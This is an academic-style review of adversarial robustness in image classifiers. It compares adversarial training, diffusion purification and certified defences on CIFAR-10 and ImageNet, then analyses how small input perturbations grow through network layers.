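AutoAttack does badly against DiffPure even with better gradients. When Lee and Kim gave it the gradients from their shorter process, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy, about 17 points more than under PGD. BPDA does badly too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring or compressing an image leaves it close to the original, so an attacker can compute gradients as if the step did nothing. A diffusion model makes large changes even to clean images, so this approximation fails.

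#### How much of the protection is randomness?

DiffPure draws new noise every time, so an attacker has to build the perturbation without knowing which noise will be used. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) measured the effect of this by attacking a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Robust accuracy was 71.9% when the test used fresh noise and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. When the attack averaged the gradient over many draws and the test used fresh noise, robust accuracy was 59.3%.

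Averaging over draws of the purifier's noise helps the attacker so little because the best perturbation varies greatly from draw to draw. Perturbations built for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over draws gave a perturbation whose correlation with the best one for the actual draw was only 0.17.

The remaining 23.7% is real protection. With the noise fixed, purification pulled similar images together, shrinking a neighbourhood of radius 1.0 around a clean image to a radius of 0.24, which leaves less room for a perturbation to reach a decision boundary. Purifiers that compressed the neighbourhood more were also more robust. The protection does not come from restoring the original picture, because purification moved the images further from their clean versions, from an ℓ2 distance of about 1.1 to about 3.6.

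Whether an attacker should know the noise is debatable. The white-box attacker in *Obfuscated Gradients* knows how a defence generates its randomness but not the values it will draw, so the 23.7% figure comes from a stricter test than usual. But attackers can often try again. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that testing a random defence once per image understates this risk. Suppose an adversarial example gets past the purifier one time in five. A single test will usually count the image as safe, but an attacker who submits it ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. An ordinary adversarially trained network gives the same answer for an image every time, so resubmitting it gains nothing.

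In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) combined repeated tests with more careful gradients. They found errors in the code behind earlier evaluations, including rounding that made the forward and backward passes use slightly different time steps. With repeated tests and corrected gradients, robustness fell below 17.19%. Classifying several purified copies of an image and taking a majority vote restored some of the lost robustness. They also defeated the vote, using smooth perturbations spread over many neighbouring pixels, but these do not keep to the usual norm limits, so that result falls outside the claim about adversarial training.

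#### Newer purifiers

Newer purifiers often adjust the image by optimisation while classifying it. TARO, for example, compares reconstructions at several noise levels and moves the image towards a combination of them. Wesego and Rooshenas report that it is more robust than earlier purifiers under adaptive attacks, but that it defends less well against ℓ2 perturbations than against ℓ∞ ones. They also warn that an attack that does not differentiate correctly through the optimisation can make such a defence look much more robust than it is.

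The comparison with adversarial training is often the weakest part of these evaluations. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies showing that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences. It uses PGD with averaged gradients for its main tests, but uses AutoAttack for the comparison with adversarial training to keep a common protocol. Adaptive attacks also take so much computation that *NADD* (2026) reports robust accuracy on only 512 images, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

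### Defences that come with a proof

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but uses it to obtain a guarantee. It classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard form of the guarantee in 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability of at least p > ½, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

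R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, which is more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is much harder to cover, because changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. If σ is 0.25 and all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95. To reach 1.74 with the same number of copies, σ would have to be at least 0.46. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise that strong hides much of the picture, and the classifier makes more mistakes.

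A diffusion model can remove some of the noise from each copy before the classifier sees it, and Yuezhang and Wei note that this has given useful guarantees. But Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues judge that the certified radius is typically smaller than perturbations that people wouldn't notice. Each prediction also takes a lot of computation because the classifier has to process thousands of copies.

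Bound propagation gives a guarantee without random sampling. It starts with the range that each pixel can take within the budget and works out a range for every activation, layer by layer. If a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie within r of the centre c, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. If the lower bound on the correct class's logit is above the upper bound on every other logit, no allowed perturbation can change the label. Certified training adjusts the weights so that this holds for as many images as possible.

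The ranges are exact for a single layer but become too wide over several, because the method does not track how activations depend on one another. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this build up with depth, and training limits them by restricting the network to functions whose ranges stay narrow, which reduces accuracy.

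RobustBench lists one such network, a five-layer model from 2020, with 44.73% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, and 32.24% is proven, so its true robustness is known to within half a percentage point. No purely empirical defence can offer that. But adversarially trained networks like those at the top of the table classify more images correctly under attack than this one does without any attack. In 2026, Chistyakova and Pautov still named lost accuracy, slow predictions and restrictions on the architecture as the main obstacles to certified methods. Another way to obtain proofs is to use networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit, which caps how far the outputs can move for a given change in the input.

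The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained network and DiffPure's classifier both use the WideResNet-28-10 architecture.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 92.16% | 67.73% | AutoAttack (RobustBench) |
| DiffPure | 90.49% | 45.83% | PGD, full gradients averaged over 20 draws (*ADBM*) |
| Diffusion purifier with known noise | 85.8% | 23.7% | PGD (Yuezhang and Wei) |
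| Bound propagation | 44.73% | 32.24% | Proof (RobustBench) |

### Does the ranking favour defences that are easy to test?

A sceptic could argue that adversarial training leads partly because it is easy to evaluate. It produces an ordinary network with usable gradients and no randomness, which is what standard attacks need. Lee and Kim say that these attacks are often tailored to adversarial training. RobustBench mainly accepts defences that AutoAttack can evaluate, and its public ranking probably draws more work to them. The top entry used 300 million synthetic images in training.

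The networks are also tested on the kind of attack they were trained on. For example, a network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 is tested on perturbations of the same type and maximum size. Wesego and Rooshenas point out that the protection is typically tied to the family of perturbations used in training, which is one of their reasons for working on purification.

Purifiers are hard to attack. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that approximated the purifier's gradient with a separate network failed. A later attack reduced a diffusion purifier's accuracy to an average of 28.1% on 64 images that the purifier had originally classified correctly. The attack took two days on two A100 data-centre graphics processors, so few research groups will repeat such a test on 10,000 images.

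A defence gets a higher score when it is hard to attack. DiffPure started at 70.64% and lost about 24 points when attacks used better gradients. Adversarial training has lost far less under better attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for the Mądry network in 2018, and RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%. Athalye and colleagues also argue that a defence is not more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one to find each adversarial example.

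The objection about matching attacks is stronger, but it only limits the claim. Adversarial training leads at the budgets researchers have agreed to test, which is little evidence of how it ranks against other kinds of change. Its lead over the original DiffPure is secure, because DiffPure scores about 20 points below an adversarially trained network of the same design, even in the more lenient tests with correct gradients. Its lead over the newest purifiers is less certain. To overtake it, a purifier built around that classifier would have to score above about 68% on the full test set, with exact gradients and several random draws for each image.

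## How much robustness does it give, and at what cost?

As of April 2026, the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench classifies 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% in 2025 for a network that the leaderboard does not list. Both results are large improvements on the Mądry network's 44.04%, but they still leave about a quarter of the images misclassified under attack.

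### What drove the gains

The table shows some of the leaderboard's entries. In the network names, the first number is the depth and the second the width.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
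| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2022 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Better training methods could account for nearly half of the gain. The 2022 entry uses the same architecture as the Mądry network and no extra images, but scores 14 points higher.

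Much of the remaining improvement came from extra images. Both 2020 entries come from the same paper, and the one trained with additional photographs is 8.7 points more robust and 5.8 points more accurate on clean images. Larger networks seem to help mainly when there is enough data. In that paper, going from a WideResNet-34-20 to a WideResNet-70-16 added only 0.3 points without extra images. With extra images, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 added 3.1 points, though that comparison starts from a smaller network.

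Synthetic images later replaced the extra photographs, and their quality mattered as well as their number. The 2023 network scored 4.6 points higher than the 2021 network after training on half as many synthetic images, which came from a better generator.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of synthetic data by training the same network with different shares of it. Training on real CIFAR-10 images alone gave 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. Using 90% synthetic images raised these to 94.40% and 73.77%. Their network was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Transformers tend to need more data than convolutional networks, so synthetic data probably helps a WideResNet less.

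### Robust overfitting

Extra images help so much partly because adversarial training overfits without them. Robust accuracy on test images typically peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and then falls. In an example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the cut comes at epoch 100. Huang, Chen and Lin point out in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) that the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays stable during this decline, so anyone tracking only those two measures will miss it.

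Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training is a separate problem that depends strongly on the perturbation budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that plain FGSM training left a network with 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255 but 61.58% at 4/255.

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training early. In their 2023 recipe, Wang, Pang and colleagues hold back 1,024 training images, attack them after every epoch, and keep the version of the network that does best on them. Wu and colleagues, who used 50 million synthetic images, didn't need to stop early. They kept the last version, and tripling training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%.

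### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. The best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list has 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 75.22% clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues reached 44.07% robust accuracy and 82.45% clean accuracy.

On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, half that for CIFAR, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Bunzel's highest AutoAttack score on the ImageNet track was 62.12%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, had already reported 71.0% for a network with a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they trained mostly on shrunken images with a single-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with three-step PGD. In a smaller trial, halving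 the height and width of the images cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

### How far could scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict what larger networks and more data would achieve on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

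L = A / N^a + B′ / D^b + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E′ remains however large they become. Both B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The team measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is zero when generated images are statistically indistinguishable from real ones:

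B′ = B · (1 + FID)^z and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^e

The lowercase letters are fitted exponents. The fitted floor E′ was 0.56 for one of the better generators, with an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images. A second formula with a different shape gave similar floors, 0.55 and 0.52.

The fit implied that earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images, and that size and data should grow at about the same rate. On this basis, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that scored 71.59%. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69% with the same training compute. They then reached 73.71% by using more compute (over 10²¹ arithmetic operations) and 300 million distinct synthetic images.

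Robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching roughly human level would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is up to a billion times the compute used for the 73.71% network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors.

The figure of 10³⁰ is much less certain than the advice about network size, because it extends the curve many orders of magnitude beyond the training runs used to fit it. It also depends on using WideResNets and the current training method. Wu and colleagues got their result with a different architecture, and a better method could change the curve entirely. Still, the prediction makes it implausible that anyone will solve the problem just by scaling up the current method.

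### When an attacked image no longer fits its label

A plateau below 100% might reflect a weakness in the networks or a flaw in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified each image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

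The attack made 727 images invalid, or 7.3% of the test set, which is less than the human error of about 10%. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. The rest were mostly too ambiguous to classify.

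A perfect score on the benchmark is therefore not a sensible goal. To get one, a network would have to classify an image as a horse after the attack had made it look like a deer to people. But invalid images account for only about a quarter of the network's failures. In the other 1,902 cases, the judges could still recognise the right class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, which still leaves a large gap.

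The human figure is also rough, because it comes from only three judges, all from the research team. The attack targeted the network, so the figure doesn't show how people would do against an attack aimed at people, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. Other teams can't just delete the same 727 images, because AutoAttack builds new perturbations for each network and may spoil different images.

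Even a network with a human-level score might not classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Exactly one network in each pair agreed with any given person, so the average agreement had to be 50%. The four networks used matched individual people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, which shows only that none was consistently closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

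### Other norms, larger budgets and other kinds of change

The scores so far are for networks tested against the kind of attack they were trained on. Huang and colleagues report that a WideResNet-70-16 trained for the ℓ∞ attack scores 70.69% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 69.78% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. When the same architecture and recipe are used to train for the ℓ2 attack instead, Croce and colleagues list the ℓ2 score as 84.97%, about 15 points higher.

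This is because the two budgets allow different changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move a single value by 127 steps if the others stay fixed, or 250 values by slightly more than eight steps each. ℓ∞ training limits each value to eight steps, so it never includes such concentrated changes.

Training against attacks in one norm can make a classifier more vulnerable to attacks in another, as a linear example shows. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the correct logit by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an ℓ2 attack of size ε lowers it by ε times the weights' Euclidean length. Suppose one classifier has a single weight of 5, another has 100 weights of 0.1, and both are equally accurate on clean data. The sums are 5 and 10, so ℓ∞ training favours the first classifier. The lengths are 5 and 1, so an ℓ2 attack lowers the first classifier's logit five times as much as the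 second's.

Something similar can happen in deep networks. When Huang and colleagues added synthetic images to the ℓ∞ training of an ImageNet transformer, its ℓ∞ score rose from 51.62% to 54.88%, but its score at an ℓ2 budget of 2 fell from 53.26% to 50.75%. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, therefore attacks networks under three norms.

Greater scale seems to help robustness transfer to attacks not used in training. The billion-parameter network of Wang, Li and colleagues, trained only for ℓ∞, beat earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by 14.2 points under ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 points under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that changes to architecture and training helped more against these attacks than against the ℓ∞ attack used in training.

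Robust accuracy also falls faster as the perturbation budget grows. The WideResNet-70-16 has a clean accuracy of 93.25%, and its robust accuracy is 89.71% at 2/255 and 70.69% at 8/255. Accuracy falls by about 1.8 points per 1/255 up to 2/255, and by about 3.2 points per 1/255 from there to 8/255. The training loss includes no perturbation larger than 8/255, so it doesn't push decision boundaries further than that from the training examples.

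Adversarial training can fail to protect a network when the change is not a small perturbation. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. This is probably because adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out. Fog is an unfavourable case, though, and adversarial training helps on average across the standard set of corruptions, which also includes noise and blur.

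Training on a different kind of attack has similar limits. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, overlaid semi-transparent geometric patterns on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned networks on the altered images. The resulting robustness carried over to patterns with new shapes but not new colours.

### The cost in clean accuracy

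Papers on robust networks usually report a network's clean accuracy but not what it would be with standard training. Bunzel supplied this comparison for 184 of the 186 defended networks in VanillaBench, using figures for a similar architecture where none had been published for the exact one. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the defended networks lose on average.

| Dataset and budget | All matches | Exact matches only |
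|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

These averages include many old networks, so they overstate the loss of clean accuracy today. The WideResNet-28-10 from the 2023 recipe has 92.44% clean accuracy, 3.6 points below the 96.0% Bunzel gives for standard training. Even this smaller gap nearly doubles the error rate on ordinary images, from 4.0% to 7.6%.

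The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. RobustBench's own undefended WideResNet-28-10 scores 94.78%, which would reduce the gap to 2.3 points. But the comparison may understate the gap for some large networks, because Bunzel had to compare the WideResNet-70-16 with a much smaller WideResNet-40-8, and many of the robust networks were trained on millions of synthetic images that the baselines lacked.

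VanillaBench ranks networks by their AutoAttack scores. MeanSparse, an operator added to a trained network's activations, ranks first on CIFAR-10 with 75.28%. Stronger attacks have since lowered its score to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without the operator. This changes the ranking but hardly affects the clean-accuracy gaps.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

With a fixed network and dataset, more robustness usually means less clean accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports results for a single-step method that avoids catastrophic overfitting. As the perturbation budget used in training rose from 2/255 to 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.0% to 85.7%, 79.8% and 71.1%. Researchers dispute whether this trade-off comes from the images or from the way we train networks.

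Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues (2019) for the view that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent. Suppose, for example, that one feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features each lean towards the label by 0.05 but have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it gives the right label almost every time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.1 can reverse that average and make it wrong almost every time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. In this example, robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points, regardless of how much training data is available.

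The alternating intervals of Zhang, Xing and colleagues, described earlier, are a related example, in which inputs from different classes lie within ε of each other. Both arguments prove that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but they use invented data and don't show that it is unavoidable for photographs. People classify clean CIFAR-10 images well and still recognise most of the attacked ones, which suggests that photographs contain enough robust information to classify both. The exceptions are the few per cent of test images that the attack turns into another class, for which no classifier can both agree with people and keep the original label.

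The leaderboard also suggests that much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from limited data and imperfect methods. Clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2018, and adding real or synthetic images improved both. Huang and colleagues improved both without synthetic images by training the classifier to make its internal features resemble those of a diffusion model. This raised a WideResNet-34-10 from 84.62% to 89.18% clean accuracy and from 55.27% to 57.71% robust accuracy. A comparison of small networks on CIFAR-100 in *Robust Alignment* (2026) also suggests that current methods are not at a fixed limit. One method scores 54.10% clean and 25.16% robust accuracy, while another scores lower on both, at 52.10% and 24.30%.

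With enough data, raising the TRADES setting β may no longer trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, as it is designed to. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 3 to 6 with 50 million synthetic images, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell from 71.31% to 70.69%.

Combining networks can also recover some of the lost clean accuracy. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of a robust network with those of a more accurate one, and RobustBench lists it at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The best single robust network on the list has 75.22% and 42.66%, so the mixture is almost eight points higher in clean accuracy and less than one point lower in robust accuracy.

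Most of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore looks avoidable, though a smaller part may be inherent. The larger drop on CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret. It could come from having a tenth as many images per class or from having more classes that resemble one another, and more data would fix only the first problem.

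## How can a small change grow as it passes through the layers?

A change too small to see can grow large enough to alter a network's output. A single unit adds up thousands of tiny changes in its inputs, and the following layers can then multiply the sum.

### One unit with many inputs

Take a unit that computes w·x from the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. If an attacker adds δ to the image, the output changes by w·δ, which is the sum of all the products w_i δ_i. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. If the attacker gives every change the same sign as its weight, the output rises by

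3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96.

If the attacker instead chooses each sign at random, the products mostly cancel. The sum of n independent terms of equal size and random sign has a standard deviation of √n times that size, here

√3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.017.

The aligned change is √n times as large, or about 55 times, although both move every colour value by the same amount.

The core of the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed is that the change in the output can grow with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the worst change is εmn. The linear explanation also accounts for why random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. When they trained a network on digits with +ε or −ε added to each pixel at random, it misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network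 trained without noise.

The same ratio applies to the distance from an image to a decision boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, measured in ℓ2 norm, to change the classification. Only about 1/√d of the noise's length points towards the boundary, so the noise has to go about √d times as far to reach it.

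Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. They also predicted that an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. In their tests on four image classifiers, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the average length was always within 10% of the prediction. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one, whereas random noise on ImageNet has to be about 400 times as long.

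### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the unit's ordinary output w·x can grow with n too. If it does, the attack changes the output by the same proportion however many inputs there are. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first on 28-by-28-pixel images and then on versions enlarged to 200 by 200. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, although the larger images had over 50 times as many pixels.

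They also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker can change the label only by turning the right half grey, which a person would notice.

The disagreement arises from how well the weights match the images. Suppose that each colour value in the earlier example typically lies 0.25 above or below its average. If the signs of these deviations are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the image moves the output by only about 0.14, far less than the attacker's 0.96. If all the signs match, the image moves the output by about 7.7, which the attacker can't reverse. Enlarging a digit preserves the match, which is why the extra pixels made no difference.

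The linear explanation gives a good account of why adversarial perturbations affect a network more than random noise of the same size, but it doesn't predict which classifiers will be vulnerable. To predict that, we also need to know why a network gives weight to patterns that contribute little to classifying ordinary images, which depends on what training rewards.

The argument applies only if deep networks are close enough to linear, and the evidence for this is mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit further and further along the FGSM direction and found that the logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) cites evidence that some adversarial examples violate this local linearity, and that less linear classifiers are not more robust. The failure of thermometer encoding, which was meant to break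 the linearity, also suggests that making a network less linear does not make it more robust.

### From one layer to many

Let δ₀ be the change to the image and δ_k the resulting change in the activations of layer k. For a small enough change, each layer acts on it almost like a matrix. This matrix is the layer's Jacobian J_k, which lists how fast each output changes with each input. The change after L layers is approximately

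δ_L ≈ J_L · … · J_2 · J_1 · δ₀.

If a layer multiplies its input by weights W_k and then applies an activation function, its Jacobian is D_k W_k, where D_k is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of the activation function at each unit.

Layer-wise amplification is the length of the change leaving a layer divided by the length of the change entering it:

a_k = ‖δ_k‖ / ‖δ_(k−1)‖

Multiplying these ratios cancels the intermediate lengths, so the total growth is exactly a_1 · a_2 · … · a_L. Small differences per layer therefore compound. Over 18 layers, a factor of 1.5 per layer multiplies the length of the change by about 1,478, a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by about 5.6, and a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.15 of the original.

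Even 5.6 may be more than an attacker needs. With the logits 5, 2 and 1 from the first section, the attacker has to close a gap of 3 between the first two. A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so it only has to change the gap by about 1.7 times its own length. However, the growth has to end up in the difference between those two logits.

Growth means little unless compared with that gap, which researchers call the margin. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) tracked AlexNet as it trained on CIFAR-10. An upper bound on how much the network could amplify a change kept rising after the network's excess error had levelled off, but the bound divided by the margin fell.

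Comparing layers of different sizes requires another correction. If a layer has four times as many activations as the previous layer, and each changes by the same amount as in the previous layer, the ℓ2 length of the change doubles. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the squared length of the change by the number of activations before comparing one layer with the next.

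### An upper limit on growth

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can enlarge the distance between two inputs. It is the smallest K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If two layers have constants K_1 and K_2, the first enlarges any distance by at most K_1 and the second enlarges the result by at most K_2, so together they enlarge it by at most K_2 K_1. The same argument for L layers gives

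K ≤ K_L · … · K_2 · K_1.

This bound holds for changes of any size, unlike the product of Jacobians. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the constant under the ℓ2 norm is the matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart.

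In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three layers that follow. Multiplying them gives an upper bound of about 793,000 for the whole network.

A small bound on this growth would rule out adversarial examples. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most K and the correct logit leads by a gap g, no perturbation shorter than g/(√2 K) can change the label. The √2 accounts for an attacker lowering the correct logit while raising another. With a gap of 3 and K = 793,000, the label is guaranteed only against perturbations shorter than about 0.000003, much less than a single step in one colour value. The true growth may be far smaller than the bound, so a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples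 exist.

The bound can be loose because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse:

diag(0.5, 2) · diag(2, 0.5) = diag(1, 1)

If two layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 2, the bound for the pair is the product, 4. But if the second layer undoes the first, the pair leaves every vector unchanged, so its true constant is 1. A network reaches the bound only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

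#### How loose is it in practice?

In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) compared the bound with three kinds of measurement on the convolutional layers of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a deeper ImageNet network. Their bound differs from that of Szegedy's group because they used different trained weights.

| Measurement | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
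| Product of layer bounds | 2,510 | 9,670,000,000,000 |
| Largest local growth on 500 images | 1.44 | Not given |
| Largest ratio among a million pairs of images | 0.0073 | 0.048 |
| The same ratio with the ReLUs removed | 0.091 | 1,100 |

For the second row, they removed the units that were inactive for a given image, multiplied the remaining matrices together and took the largest singular value of the product. This value is the largest factor by which a very small change to that image can grow. For AlexNet, the product of the layer bounds is over 1,700 times larger.

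Zou and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. A layer often cannot produce the signal that the next layer would stretch most, and ReLUs and pooling tend to bring signals closer together. The last row supports the second reason, since removing the ReLUs raised the ratio about twelvefold in AlexNet and more than 20,000-fold in GoogLeNet.

Comparing pairs of ordinary photographs is a poor way to estimate the effect of an attack. The direction in which a change grows most varies from image to image, and growth along it is high only close to the image. The difference between two unrelated photographs is large and not aligned with such a direction, so the growth measured between them is about 200 times lower than the largest local growth.

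AlexNet is easy to fool even with a local growth of around 1. Zou and colleagues moved each of 50 images along its most-stretched direction until the label changed, which took perturbations with an ℓ2 length of around 1,000 on the 0-to-255 scale. Spread over AlexNet's roughly 155,000 input values, that is about two and a half steps per value. The later fully connected layers may add some growth, but most of the effect could come from combining many small changes, as in the single linear unit.

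*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. Researchers who want a guarantee therefore look for tighter bounds, often ones that hold only near a particular image.

### Lyapunov exponents

The study of chaotic systems has a standard measure of local growth, the Lyapunov exponent. It gives the average rate at which two nearby starting points move apart over time. For a network, the layers take the place of time steps. Since a network has only finitely many layers, researchers use the finite-time version:

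λ(x) = (1/L) · log σ(x)

Here σ(x) is the largest singular value of the product of the Jacobians J_L … J_1 at the input x. If the fastest-growing change increases by a factor of 1.5 in each layer, λ is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A λ of zero means no net growth, and a negative λ means every small change shrinks.

In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) first measured these exponents on an artificial problem with two inputs and a circular boundary between two classes. Their networks were fully connected and used tanh, a smooth activation function. After training, the exponent was high in a narrow ridge along the boundary and low on either side. A small step in the input across this ridge changes the output from one class to the other.

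The ridges became sharper as Storm and colleagues added layers, but the total growth levelled off instead of continuing to multiply. The network only had to turn the small distance between neighbouring points of different classes into an output difference of about 1. Once it could do that, training did not push the amplification higher.

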